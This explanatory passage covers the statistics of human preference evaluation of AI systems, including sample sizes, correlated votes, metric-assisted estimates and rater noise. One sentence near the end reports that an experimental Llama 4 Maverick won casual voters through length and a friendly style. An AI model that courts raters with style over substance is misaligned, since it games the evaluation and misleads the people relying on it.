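Suppose people prefer the new system 55% of the time. A developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this with a two-sided 5% test, which treats equal systems as different only 5% of the time. If the systems are equal, the observed share among n independent comparisons has a standard error of 0.5/√n, and the test requires a result at least 1.96 standard errors above 50%. To reach that threshold 80% of the time, the true share must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. At a true share of 55%, the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45)/√n, or 0.497/√n. Therefore

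0.05 = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.497)/√n,

which gives √n = 1.398/0.05 ≈ 28 and n ≈ 780. At three minutes each, that is 39 hours of work.

| True preference for the new system | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 70% | about 50 |

The comparisons must be independent. Ten people who each judge the same 78 pairs produce 780 votes, but if votes on the same pair have a correlation of 0.1, they give only as much information as about 410 independent votes (780/(1 + 9 × 0.1)).

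Automatic scores can reduce the cost without replacing people. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, estimate one translation system's lead over another as

λ × (metric lead on unrated passages) + (human lead − λ × metric lead on rated passages).

λ controls how much weight the metric gets. Suppose λ is 1, and the new system leads by 4 points on the metric across 800 unrated passages. On 80 randomly chosen passages that people also rated, it leads by 5 points on the metric but only 1 point in the human ratings. The metric overstates the lead by 4 points on those 80 passages, so the corrected estimate is 4 + (1 − 5) = 0. The correction works even for a system tuned to the metric, because people rate that system's own outputs.

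In tests on WMT data, 95% confidence intervals from an LLM judge alone contained the true difference between two systems' human ratings only about 30% of the time. Intervals that combined the judge's scores with human ratings did so close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human ratings alone. When most passages have no human rating, the share of ratings saved is about the square of the correlation between the human and metric differences, so a correlation of 0.5 saves 25% and one of 0.2 saves 4%. With human ratings alone, using different passages for each system increased the variance by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset, and a developer would need that many more ratings to compensate.

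### The limits of human raters

Annotators typically agree on which answer is better only 60% to 75% of the time, according to Coste and colleagues. Suppose careful raters would prefer a new system 60% of the time, but hurried raters reverse a random 25% of those choices. The observed preference falls to 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55%, and the number of comparisons needed to detect it rises from about 190 to 780.

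More votes reduce random mistakes but not preferences that the raters share. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators provide the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice as many as the nine language models. This comparison favours people, because the "correct" labels came from the same annotators. Casual voters also reward length and a friendly style, as the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick showed, and may not notice an invented citation. Checking for such errors takes experts or more time, which makes each comparison more expensive.

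Human ratings are also hard to compare across systems rated at different times. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests language models on executives' decisions, warns that a new group of evaluators would give different scores and that researchers gradually lose access to the original experts. A developer who wants to compare next year's system with this year's may therefore have to pay for new ratings of both.
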